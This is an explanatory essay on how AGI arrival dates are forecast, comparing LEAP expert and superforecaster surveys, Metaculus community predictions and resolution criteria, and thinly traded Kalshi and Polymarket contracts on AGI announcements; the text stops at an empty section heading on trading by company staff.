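The experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Superforecasters receive half as much as experts for each survey and spend twice as long on it. Participants can also win prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations.

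LEAP's experts are more eminent than the typical AI Impacts respondent, but LEAP has the same difficulty getting people to take part. About 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts on its recruitment lists completed a survey, and only 3.5% of those on the industry list did. Staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of the people originally targeted but only 8% of respondents to the first survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 14% of the target group but 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the responses to correct for this, and the main results barely changed. Like AI Impacts' checks, reweighting can't correct for differences of opinion between people with similar backgrounds.

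Each survey has five or six questions, with background information, any past data, and rules for deciding the answer. For quantities such as AI's share of electricity use, forecasters usually give three figures, which they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. They also explain their reasoning in writing.

Questions that depend on what the panel itself will say later are easy to misread. One asked what percentage of panellists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of AI progress. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the original report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" is predicting that it will be a minority view, not giving the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed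 this out.

### AGI dates in 2026

LEAP's AGI question, from the survey of April and May 2026, also depends on a future vote, but it does ask for a probability. To count as AGI under the question, a system must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary instead gives a higher standard, a system that beats "the top human performance" on most non-physical work tasks.

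The median superforecaster and the median expert both gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. Superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028 and experts by 2030, but the public not until 2037.

The experts' published range for AGI, 2039 to 2065, appears to show how uncertain the typical expert is, not how much experts disagree with each other. Across LEAP's first three surveys, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for 49%. If the same holds for AGI, the middle half of the experts' combined forecast would span about 37 years instead of 26, because adding a second source of variance about equal to the first makes the spread about 1.4 times as wide.

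Experts disagreed widely on a 2025 question about whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave this more than an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it less than 30%.

People's professions explain little of the disagreement between forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found the same when they asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the American economy. The forecasts varied more within these groups than between them.

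### Why did the order reverse?

The simplest explanation for the gap between 2047 and 2050 is chance. If superforecasters' dates are spread about as widely as the typical expert's own range, the median of 60 people has a standard error of roughly three years. The gap is no bigger than that, so another 60 superforecasters might well have given a later date than the experts. The narrowing of the gap from 14 years still needs an explanation.

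The conditional wording of LEAP's question could in theory have closed the gap between superforecasters and experts. XPT forecasters gave a date without any condition, while LEAP forecasters had to assume that AGI arrives this century, which removes the very late dates that make a sceptic's median later. But the XPT's Bostrom question suggests that this effect is too small to close the gap. Superforecasters gave a 74.8% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2100, and experts gave 85%. Dividing each group's 2050 figure by its 2100 figure gives a rough conditional forecast for 2050 of 27% for superforecasters and 54% for experts, which is still a large gap.

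The XPT and LEAP also had different experts. Those in the XPT had joined a tournament about human extinction, and many studied such risks professionally. LEAP sought out prominent scientists, economists and company staff, who may already have expected later dates. This difference could have brought the expert median closer to the superforecasters', but it can't explain why the superforecasters' dates moved so much.

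In a follow-up survey from November 2022 to February 2023, XPT participants estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI could cheaply replace all human labour or transform society as profoundly. Superforecasters gave 13% and experts 25%. In 2026, both groups' answers to LEAP implied about a 40% chance of AGI by around 2050. LEAP's definition is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work, but it was the same for both groups. Superforecasters seem to have raised their estimates more than experts did.

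LEAP provides cleaner evidence of this because the same people answered the same question twice. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so more than half of the gap closed in nine months. The reversal is only partial, because superforecasters still expect slightly less impact by 2040 than experts do, even though they now expect AGI slightly sooner.

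Superforecasters may have changed their forecasts more because they are used to changing their minds when new evidence arrives. They may also have had more to learn, since someone who had followed language models closely before 2022 would have found ChatGPT less surprising than someone who mostly forecast elections. These results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Knowledge of AI or practice at forecasting?

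An AI researcher can tell an impressive demonstration from a real advance, and may know which problems no method has solved yet. But researchers seldom have to put a probability on an event and then see how they scored. Superforecasters have done this many times. In the original tournaments, they were identified by their rank at the end of seasons that lasted about nine months and generally included more than 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023).

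Some of what made superforecasters successful should carry over to AI, including their patience, which is as useful for forecasting AI as for forecasting elections. In the reciprocal-scoring experiment, 17 superforecasters were more accurate than any other group at picking a central estimate. They also typically spent 135 minutes on the questions, compared with about 41 for members of the public competing for the same kind of prize.

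Practice also seems to make forecasts more consistent. In the survey after the XPT, participants twice estimated the chance of the same event, a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. AI experts gave it a 15% chance by 2070 but only a 5% chance by 2100, even though anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Superforecasters made the same mistake by a much smaller margin, with 3.8% and 3%. Nobody was paid for accuracy in this survey, so some of the errors may be due to carelessness.

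Superforecasters may also be too slow to believe in a dramatic change in technology if they have learned from hundreds of political questions that most dramatic events don't happen by the deadline. Governments usually survive, for example, and treaties usually aren't signed in time. The record so far doesn't show whether experts' or superforecasters' long-range views deserve more trust. The two groups were about equally accurate on XPT questions that had come due by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

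A few people have both expertise in AI and skill at forecasting. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters the same questions about AI speeding up its own development. Larger groups of such specialists would be useful, though they may have joined the field because they expected AI to matter soon.

So far, there is little reason to trust either knowledge of AI or forecasting skill much more than the other for predicting the date of AGI. Knowledge of AI is probably easier to acquire than calibration, because a superforecaster can read papers and question researchers, while learning calibration takes years of scored forecasts. LEAP may partly fill both groups' gaps, because it gives panellists background on AI and will show them how accurate their earlier forecasts were.

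LEAP also publishes its results, so panellists can see what everyone else predicted. The experts and superforecasters started with different views in 2022, but by 2026 they had also watched the same models come out. Their agreement on a date around 2050 is therefore weaker evidence for that date than if the two groups had reached it separately.

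## How do forecasting platforms arrive at a date, and who takes part?

LEAP chooses its panellists and pays them for every survey. Metaculus, the best-known forecasting platform, is open to anyone and mostly rewards accuracy with points and medals. Its users can usually see the group's current answer before giving their own. The date journalists quote from the site therefore depends heavily on who has visited lately. It also depends on a list of tests, some of which may never be run.

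### From curves to a median

To forecast a date, a user moves sliders to draw a probability curve over a range of years. The curve can combine up to five humps, so they can put a 30% probability on the next few years and spread the rest over the century.

Metaculus keeps each user's latest forecast, ranks them from oldest to newest, and gives the one in position n a weight proportional to e^√n, so newer forecasts count more. On yes-or-no questions, the community prediction is the weighted median of the users' probabilities. On numeric questions, it is the weighted average of their probability curves, as Metaculus explains in its analysis of a 2026 tournament. Date questions use the same kind of curve. The site leaves out forecasts by bots unless a reader asks for them.

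Suppose five people have forecast the arrival of AGI:

| | Weight | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita (oldest forecast) | 9% | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Hugo | 14% | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Ines | 19% | 15% | 40% | 60% |
| Jonas | 25% | 30% | 60% | 75% |
| Kim (newest forecast) | 32% | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| Weighted average | | 28% | 50% | 66% |
| Unweighted average | | 22% | 42% | 58% |

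The community's median date is 2035. With equal weights it would be about 2038, because Gita and Hugo, who expect AGI later, would count for more.

Now suppose Gita returns to the site and clicks to reaffirm her old forecast. Her forecast is now the most recent, so its weight rises to 32% and everyone else's falls. The chance by 2035 drops from 50% to 42%, and the median moves to about 2038, although nobody has changed their forecast.

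A small group of recent forecasters can strongly affect the community prediction on a large question, though one person has little effect. If 1,800 people have forecasts on a question, the newest 57 or so forecasts carry half the weight, and the oldest 90% share about 11%. The rule lets the community prediction respond quickly to news, but the total of 1,800 overstates how many people have much influence on today's date.

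Once the outcome is known, Metaculus scores users on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, according to its *Scores FAQ*. As with the Brier score, users maximize their expected score by giving the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has an 80% chance can expect 28 points for saying 80%, but only 21 for saying 90%, because the loss if the event doesn't happen grows from 132 points to 232. A separate "peer" score compares each user with everyone else on the question. Users with good scores earn places on public leaderboards and yearly medals, and some tournaments also pay cash.

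### Four tests, twice over

Metaculus has two main AGI questions. The older, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), opened on 18 January 2020 and concerns a fairly modest system. The newer is about the "first general AI system", and its forecast is the one most people cite as the Metaculus AGI date. For either question to resolve, a single system has to meet all four conditions, so a company can't qualify by combining a chess program, a chatbot and a robot.

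| Question | Condition | Where things stand |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Pass a text-based Turing test of the type used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Models have passed short tests of this kind in university experiments, but the Loebner contest has ended |
| | Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023, so newer models can probably do it, but developers seldom report this test now |
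| | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | GPT-4 reached the score in 2023, but outsiders can't check the limit on training data |
| | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Specialised programs have mastered the game with far more play, but no well-known general model has done it within the limit |
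| First general AI system | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | No well-known result |
| | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari Formula One car from written instructions | Depends on robotics, with no well-known result |
| | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | Leading models passed the 90% average in 2024, but the subject minimum is harder |
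| | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt | Probably within reach, but developers seldom report it |

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* includes a copy of the second question, which specifies that judges in the adversarial Turing test, who try to expose the machine, can exchange files with it as in an ordinary messaging app.

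Some of these conditions have little to do with how intelligent a system is. Models trained on much of the internet have almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams, so a strict reading could disqualify a system that gets every answer right. Researchers have also found mistakes in many MMLU questions, especially in virology, so a system that knows the subject perfectly could lose marks where the answer key is wrong.

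A confident, credible statement from the developers that their system could pass every test is enough to resolve the question, even if nobody formally runs them all. But a company that wants to sell office software has little reason to make such a statement about an Atari game or a model car. The question's author and two AI experts can settle disputes.

A question with four conditions resolves when a system meets the last of them. If T₁ to T₄ are the dates on which AI first meets each condition, then the question can't resolve before

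T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄)

Suppose a user expects AI to pass the three non-robotic tests for a "general AI system" by 2028, do most office work by 2030, and assemble the car in 2034. She should enter 2034, when AI would pass the last test. A reader who uses "AGI" to mean AI that does most office work, and takes 2034 as her AGI forecast, will think she expects it four years later than she does.

Related forecasts suggest that the date for the first "general" AI system is mostly a forecast about robots. In October 2025, users' median for that system was June 2033. Their median for weakly general AI was October 2027, and they expected the first superintelligent AI about 33 months after that, or around July 2030. It would be strange to expect superintelligence three years before general intelligence, unless the later date were mostly about robots. The July 2030 date is a rough sum, and only 332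 people had answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,800 for general AI.

A question may also end without a date. Metaculus annuls a question if its wording doesn't settle the outcome, and then nobody receives a score. Before annulment was an option, one question asked when a fusion reactor would reach ignition, and administrators marked it as ambiguous because its author hadn't clearly defined ignition.

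### Why did the weak-AGI date move later?

In 2020, the median for the first general AI system was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. Hadshar recorded both medians on 31 October 2022, and Metaculus's own pages supply the later ones:

| Reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
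| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The median forecast on the general-AI question moved earlier mostly before 2025. Since then it has stayed within a range of about a year. In March 2026 it was September 2032, according to Longterm Wiki, which keeps copies of forecasting pages.

The weak-AGI median on Metaculus has moved more oddly. It was 19 April 2027 at the end of August 2025, but by late July 2026 it had shifted sixteen months later, to 23 August 2028. Over the same period, AI improved on almost every measure, including the length of the software tasks it could complete.

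Between October 2025 and July 2026, the weak-AGI median moved ten months later while the general-AI median moved eight months earlier. A general loss of confidence in AI progress doesn't explain both changes, because users should then have moved their forecasts for general AI, the harder question, later as well.

The weak-AGI date could have moved simply because time passed and the question stayed open. In August 2025, users gave a 25% chance of weak AGI by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. If a forecaster held this view and by late July 2026 had learned only that the question was still open, she would rule out the dates that had passed. Those dates held a little over a third of her probability, which she would spread over the remaining dates in proportion to the probability they already had. Her new median would be the date by which she had originally given about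 a 68% chance, some time in 2029.

The actual median of August 2028 is earlier than that, so users' expectations for the remaining years may have become slightly more optimistic even though the headline date moved later. The calculation is rough because it interpolates between three published points. Metaculus can also decide later that a system met the conditions on an earlier date, so users can still give past dates some probability.

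The passage of time should have changed forecasts on the harder question much less. In October 2025, users gave a 25% chance of general AI by October 2028, so nine months without it ruled out only outcomes they already thought unlikely.

Old forecasts carry little weight individually, but they can keep past dates in the average. When users gave a 25% chance by 9 January 2026, little more than four months away, some of that probability was probably on dates that had already passed. When someone updates an old forecast, the median can move later even if their view of AI hasn't changed.

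The number of forecasters on the weak-AGI question rose from 1,674 to about 1,800. If no existing users had updated their forecasts, the roughly 125 newcomers would have held nearly four-fifths of the weight, enough to move the date by themselves. But the harder question also gained users, and its median moved the other way, so newcomers could explain the shift only if they were pessimistic about the easier question alone.

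Metaculus' question about "weakly general AI" used to be titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The new title can't explain the recent movement in the forecast, because Metaculus (2023) was already using it by March 2023. The question's conditions could still affect the forecast, since a year's delay in testing a system on an Atari game matters much more with a median two years away than it did when AGI seemed decades off.

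The passage of time, together with users updating old forecasts, best fits how both medians moved. The later date is therefore poor evidence that AI progress has slowed.

### Who chooses to forecast AGI?

Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* presents open membership as a strength, since anyone with useful information can contribute it. But the participants are self-selected, so they are unlikely to represent any wider group. Unlike AI Impacts, Metaculus has no list of invited people to compare them with.

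The AGI questions show how many people forecast, but not their occupations, ages or countries. In March 2023 the company announced its first user survey in nearly three years, and christian promised in *christian's shortform* to share what it learned. A breakdown of the people who forecast AGI dates would be more useful than one of all users, because someone who forecasts elections may never open an AI question.

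Metaculus seems to attract people interested in effective altruism and AI. It lists both among its main subjects and describes its community as "often inspired by altruistic causes". One of its founders, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the safety of AI and other technologies. People in these circles have often thought about AGI for years.

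Activity is also uneven. By October 2025 the weak-AGI question had about 1,700 forecasters and 565 comments. Users can also vote on factors that might change the date. A joke about an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna had 22 votes, while delays in connecting data centres to the power grid had none. These votes suggest that some visitors take the page less seriously than the people who quote it, though they don't show that the forecasts are careless.

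**Samotsvety and the superforecasters.** Comparing two groups of skilled forecasters gives a better idea of how much interest in AI might matter. Samotsvety, a small forecasting group with a strong record, met on 21 January 2023 to update its AGI forecast at Epoch AI's request. 80,000 Hours gives the result as about a 28% chance by 2030, while Hadshar gives 31%. The XPT's superforecasters typically gave about a 5% chance by 2035 and 25% by 2048.

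Both groups had shown skill at forecasting, but Samotsvety's members had engaged much more with AI. Samotsvety (2022) describes an earlier discussion of a report on AI systems that seek power. The author had expected a lot of scepticism, but almost all the forecasters gave at least a 5% chance that such systems would disempower humanity by 2070.

The groups also answered different questions. Samotsvety (2023) defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against someone in the top 5% of people, with experts on hand to help that person. The XPT required a system to pass four separate tests. It replaced Metaculus's model car test with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which removed the need for a robot, although 80,000 Hours describes the two definitions as the same.

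Timing probably also explains some of the gap. ChatGPT came out in the twelve weeks between the end of the XPT and Samotsvety's meeting, and Samotsvety itself had given considerably later dates in 2022.

Metaculus helps separate the two effects because its median for the first general AI system is available for the day the XPT closed. That median was 2040, twenty years earlier than the superforecasters' 2060, even though the Metaculus definition required a robot and theirs didn't, which should have made the Metaculus date later. ChatGPT's release can't explain a gap between forecasts from the same day, so who took part seems to matter a great deal.

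It is less clear which group this counts against. People who follow AI closely may have seen things in 2022 that generalists had missed. 80,000 Hours notes that the superforecasters' predictions about the growth of computing power for training have already proved wrong. But people who follow AI closely may also have been doing so because they expected it to transform the world.

### Small rewards for distant dates

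A forecaster on Metaculus has little to gain from correctly predicting when AGI will arrive, because the site averages a user's score over the whole period a question is scheduled to stay open. If the question resolves early, the user scores zero for the remaining time.

The empty time counts because some questions, such as whether someone new will land on the Moon before 2030, can resolve early only if the answer is yes. If the empty time didn't count, users could gain by forecasting nearly 100% on these questions at first and lowering their forecasts near the deadline.

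The weak-AGI question is scheduled to stay open from 2020 until 2200. If it resolves in mid-2028, the remaining 95% or so of that period will count as zero under the standard scoring rule. The best possible score on a question of this type is 183 points, but a forecaster who had earned that score continuously since the first day would end up with fewer than nine points, below the median of 14 for such questions.

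The long wait for a result weakens the incentive further. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 can't be proved right for decades, and Metaculus may not exist by then. Users who care about their rank do better to spend their time on questions that resolve this year. Nobody can learn much from experience either, because according to *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, there are few public records of scored forecasts made more than about a year ahead.

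Metaculus has tried several remedies. It counts long-running questions toward medals that cover longer periods, so they don't compete directly with quick ones. It also runs cash-prize tournaments on questions that resolve within months. According to its news page, in August 2025 it offered $5,000 for comments in a tournament on the paths AI might take, which let it reward good reasoning before the outcome was known.

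Metaculus now automatically withdraws forecasts that users don't reaffirm. By default, a forecast lasts for 10% of the question's lifetime. That works well for a one-year question, but on a 180-year question, a forecast made in January 2020 would stand for 18 years, until 2038. Users can choose a shorter period, and Metaculus could help by setting one for all its AGI questions.

The forecasts can still be useful despite weak rewards, because many people forecast AGI because they want to know the answer and may take as much care as they would for a prize. The platform also has advantages over surveys. Users can respond to a new model within minutes instead of waiting for the next round of questions. Anyone can read the conditions, object to them in the comments and check how the median has moved. Users also build public records on other questions, although the community has been less accurate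 on AI than on most subjects. *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* reports a Brier score of 0.210 on AI questions, against 0.127 overall.

Metaculus could make its AGI dates much easier to interpret by publishing a separate forecast for each of the four conditions, which would show how much of the 2032 date is due to the model car. It could also report how many people had updated their forecasts in the past three months, and show their median next to everyone else's.

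## What does the price of an AGI contract mean when few people trade it?

Prediction market traders lose money if they wrongly expect AGI in 2028, while Metaculus users lose only points. Having money at stake should attract people who know something and discourage those who don't, as long as enough people trade. The two biggest prediction markets are Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency. Very few people trade on AGI on either one.

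### From a price to a probability

Traders can buy "no" shares as well as "yes" shares. Exactly one of the two pays $1, so a pair is always worth $1. Someone who buys "yes" at 13 cents gains 87 cents if she is right and loses 13 cents if she is wrong, so she breaks even on average if the chance of "yes" is 13%. People who think the chance is higher have a reason to buy "yes", and people who think it is lower have a reason to buy "no". The price settles where the money on the two sides balances.

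A contract has two prices at any moment. The bid is the most anyone is offering to pay, and the ask is the least anyone will accept. If the bid is 12 cents and the ask is 13, the price is fairly precise. If the bid is 5 cents and the ask is 35, a website may show the midpoint of 20 cents, although nobody has traded at that price.

Volume is the total amount traded since the contract opened, and open interest is the number of shares that people still hold. Open interest falls when traders close their positions.

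Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI by the end of 2026 shows how little trading can set a price. By 11 June 2026 it had drawn 504 traders and about $78,000 in volume, or about $23 per transaction, according to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades. The 25 most recent entries in the trade list cover about six days and pair up into eleven trades, totaling 329 shares that could pay out $329 at most.

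One account was offering to sell "yes" at 13 cents. Another was offering to sell "no" at 88 cents, which is equivalent to offering to buy "yes" at 12. Each of the eleven trades involved one of these two accounts, so for most of a week the "market probability" of 12–13% came from their standing offers. More than half of the shares traded came from matching a holder of "yes" with a holder of "no" when both were selling, which cancels both shares. Those trades added to the volume and reduced the open interest.

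### What the contracts cost

Kalshi has one set of contracts on an AGI announcement by OpenAI and another on an announcement by any company. The Kalshi prices below come from two pages of a crypto wallet that also offers the contracts, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* and Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*

| Who announces AGI | Exchange | Deadline | Price of "yes" | Date of price |
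|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Polymarket | End of 2026 | 12–13¢ | 11 June 2026 |
| OpenAI | Kalshi | End of 2026 | 15¢ | April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Kalshi | End of 2027 | 26¢ | April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Kalshi | End of 2029 | 44¢ | April 2026 |
| Any company | Kalshi | End of 2028 | 64¢ | Undated |
| Any company | Kalshi | End of 2029 | 71¢ | Undated |
| Any company | Kalshi | End of 2030 | 73¢ | Undated |

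Prices for contracts with different deadlines give a rough probability distribution over dates. The OpenAI prices imply an 85% chance that the company won't have announced AGI before 2027, and an 11% chance that it will announce it during that year. If it hasn't announced AGI by the start of 2027, the chance that it does so that year is therefore 11/85, or about 13%. The same calculation for 2028 and 2029 gives about 13% a year. If that rate continued, the cumulative chance of an announcement would reach 50% in late 2030.

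The any-company prices are harder to interpret. They imply a 19% chance that a company will announce AGI in 2029 if none has done so before that year, but only a 7% chance for 2030 on the same condition. There is no obvious reason for companies to become so much less likely to claim AGI, and a few old offers that nobody has traded against could easily produce the drop. By mid-2026, the contract for announcements before 2030 had only about $3,000 in trading volume.

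The Polymarket price has also been oddly steady. In late 2025 The Information reported that Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in 2026. If the chance was 13% and spread evenly over the year, it should have fallen to about 7% by 11 June. The price was still 12–13 cents. Traders may have become more confident about the second half of the year, or too few may have been paying attention. Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* recorded $10 of trading in 24 hours on 18 May, when the price was 14 cents, up 1.5 points in a week.

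### The cost of moving a price by ten points

To move the Polymarket price from 13 to 23 cents, a trader would have to buy every "yes" share on offer below 23 cents. Struct put the contract's liquidity, roughly the total value of open offers, at $9,139. If half of that value was in offers to sell "yes" shares, spread evenly over the one-cent steps from 13 to 99 cents, moving the price to 23 cents would cost about $525.

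The buyer would own about 3,100 shares. If the true chance were 12%, they would be worth about $370 on average, so her expected loss would be around $155 rather than the full amount she spent.

Offers tend to cluster near the current price, so the real cost may have been one or two thousand dollars, and could hardly have been more than $9,000. Keeping the price at 23 cents would cost more, since other traders could profit by buying "no". But when two accounts do most of the trading, others might not notice for a few days, which is long enough for a journalist to report that the chance of AGI has nearly doubled. Bond and share markets are much larger, so moving them would cost far more.

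### The cost of waiting

A trader who buys a contract that runs to the end of 2029 can't spend that money elsewhere in the meantime. Suppose she could earn 4% a year in a savings account and the contract has 3.5 years left. A dollar saved would grow to 1.04^3.5, or about $1.147. If she gives the event a probability p, the most she should pay for "yes" is

p / 1.04^3.5

At 50% that is about 44 cents. At any higher price, she would do better on average to leave the money in the bank.

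The effect is larger for unlikely events. A trader who gives AGI a 5% chance expects a "no" contract to pay 95 cents on average, which is worth only 83 cents to him today. If "yes" trades at 17 cents, "no" costs about 83 cents, so he gains nothing by buying it, even though the price of "yes" is more than three times his own estimate.

Kalshi removes most of this problem by paying interest on open positions as well as cash. When Kalshi introduced the scheme, the rate was 4.05% a year, and its help page later gave a variable rate of 3.50%. The trader then gives up only about half a percentage point a year:

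| Over 3.5 years, with savings at 4% | No interest on positions | Kalshi's 3.50% |
|---|---|---|
| Most to pay for "yes" at a 50% chance | 44¢ | 49¢ |
| Most to pay for "no" at a 5% chance of the event | 83¢ | 93¢ |
| "Yes" price that can stand if everyone gives it 5% | 17¢ | 7¢ |
| Beliefs that give no reason to trade at 44¢ | 36% to 50% | 43% to 45% |

The last row applies to Kalshi's 44-cent price for an OpenAI announcement before 2030. If positions earned no interest, neither someone who put the probability at 36% nor someone who put it at 50% would trade at that price.

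Customers earn interest only if their average monthly balance is at least $250, so the first column still applies to people with smaller accounts. The rate can also change at any time, which matters to someone buying a contract that lasts for years.

Traders can sell before the deadline, but they may get a low price if few people are trading. Kalshi's *Portfolio* warns that the value displayed for a position is not a guaranteed selling price.

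Interest matters much less for Polymarket's contract, which had under seven months left in June. Even with no interest on positions, anyone who put the chance of "yes" below about 10% could expect to beat a savings account by buying "no" at 88 cents. A trader who put it at 5% would expect to make about 7 cents a share, or 5 cents after subtracting lost interest. On a thousand shares that is $50, which is little compensation for reading the rules and following the news until December.

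### An announcement is not AGI

All of these contracts pay if a company *announces* AGI. Nobody tests the system. A company could build AGI and keep quiet, perhaps because it feared regulators, or it could claim AGI for publicity without having built it. A trader therefore has to combine two routes to a payout:

P(announcement) = P(AGI) × P(announcement if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(announcement if no AGI)

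Suppose Lena gives AGI a 60% chance before 2030. She thinks there is a 70% chance that its maker would announce it, and a 5% chance of a false claim if AGI doesn't arrive. She therefore puts the chance of an announcement, true or false, at 42% + 2% = 44%. Omar gives AGI only a 10% chance. He thinks there is an 80% chance that its maker would announce it, and a 40% chance of a false claim if it doesn't arrive, so his total is 8% + 36% = 44%. Both would regard 44 cents as a fair price, although Lena thinks AGI is six times as likely as Omar does.

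The exact rules differ between contracts:

| Contract | What has to happen | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, OpenAI | OpenAI or an official representative announces that it has created AGI | Mainly OpenAI, but also "a consensus of credible reporting" |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | OpenAI |
| Kalshi, any company | A company explicitly states that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI | The company, American securities filings, or any of 19 news outlets |

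Under the any-company rules, a claim to have an "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" system doesn't count. But the claim can come from any public company, or from a private one that at least two of the listed outlets have covered, so a start-up with good publicity and a weak product could trigger the payout. That probably helps explain why these contracts cost so much more than those on OpenAI.

The play-money site Manifold has markets on when AGI will arrive, regardless of who announces it. In late 2025 its traders thought AGI was equally likely to come before or after 2036, according to The Information. A few months later, Kalshi's prices implied even odds that OpenAI would announce AGI by about 2030. The sites have different traders and the Kalshi date is an extrapolation, but the gap is what one would expect if traders thought a company might claim AGI well before it existed.

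### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close to triggering these contracts on 3 September 2026, at the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra. He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he said, "I think it might be about this model," but he left users to decide whether it met the definition.

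Holders of "yes" on Polymarket had a reasonable case. Brockman is an official representative of OpenAI, he was speaking at its launch event, and Axios attributed his closing line to the company in its headline. Holders of "no" could answer that he had given a personal opinion, and that a company announcing a fact doesn't ask its customers to decide whether it is true.

The case is weaker under Kalshi's rules. Its OpenAI contract relies on confirmation from OpenAI, and an executive's personal view is not obviously a company announcement. Its contract covering any company accepts Axios as a source and "reached" as wording, but requires an explicit statement that the company has reached AGI. In Axios's report, "reached" is the reporter's paraphrase, and Brockman does not say in either of his quoted remarks that OpenAI has AGI.

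Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). His statement was much plainer than anything Brockman had said, but it shouldn't count under any of the three sets of rules, because Huang doesn't speak for OpenAI and wasn't claiming that Nvidia had built AGI. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

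After remarks like these, a contract's price can rise without anyone changing their mind about AI. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 40% chance that the people who settle the contract will accept Brockman's words as an announcement and, if they don't, a 10% chance that OpenAI will make a clearer one by December. He should value "yes" at 40% + 60% × 10%, or 46 cents. Of that, 40 cents comes from his forecast of how other people will interpret Brockman's words.

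### Who settles a dispute?

Kalshi settles its contracts itself, using the sources named in the rules. Polymarket uses a system called UMA. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* says that only approved users can propose an outcome for the OpenAI contract. The proposal stands unless someone challenges it within a short period. If the challenge isn't resolved, people who own UMA's digital tokens vote on the answer, and they may also hold shares in the contract they are judging.

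The best-known dispute was over a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. Traders bet over $200 million on it. In June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, and several news outlets called the outfit a suit. Polymarket said there was no consensus in credible reporting, and the contract settled as "no" after the token holders voted.

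The OpenAI contract also relies on a consensus of credible reporting, and journalists could disagree about Brockman's words as easily as they did about Zelensky's jacket. The rules name OpenAI as the main source but don't cover what happens if the company and the press disagree. ClearMarket gives the rules a "C" for clarity because they cite several sources without a tie-break. Orrery rates the same contract as low risk because it finds no obvious warning signs in the listing. The dispute over the jacket makes ClearMarket's rating look more sensible than Orrery's.

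Kalshi has built an AI agent, partly to deal with problems in the wording of its contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Kalshi Creates AI Agent to Smooth Prediction Market Contracts*. Better wording would help with statements like Brockman's, but a contract on announcements would still measure whether AGI is announced, not whether it has been achieved.

On Manifold, the person who creates a market normally decides the outcome, and traders often negotiate the details in the comments. In *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI*, one user asked what would happen if OpenAI claimed AGI before making $100 billion in profit, and was told that a literal claim would clearly count. The market also covered hints, so Brockman's remarks would easily have settled it if he had made them before the end-of-2025 deadline.

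Anyone can open a market on Manifold, and some are tiny. *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* showed a 9% chance with only 12 traders. Manifold also uses play money, so traders have no financial reward for correcting an implausible price, although some people will do it for the satisfaction of being right.

### Trading by company staff

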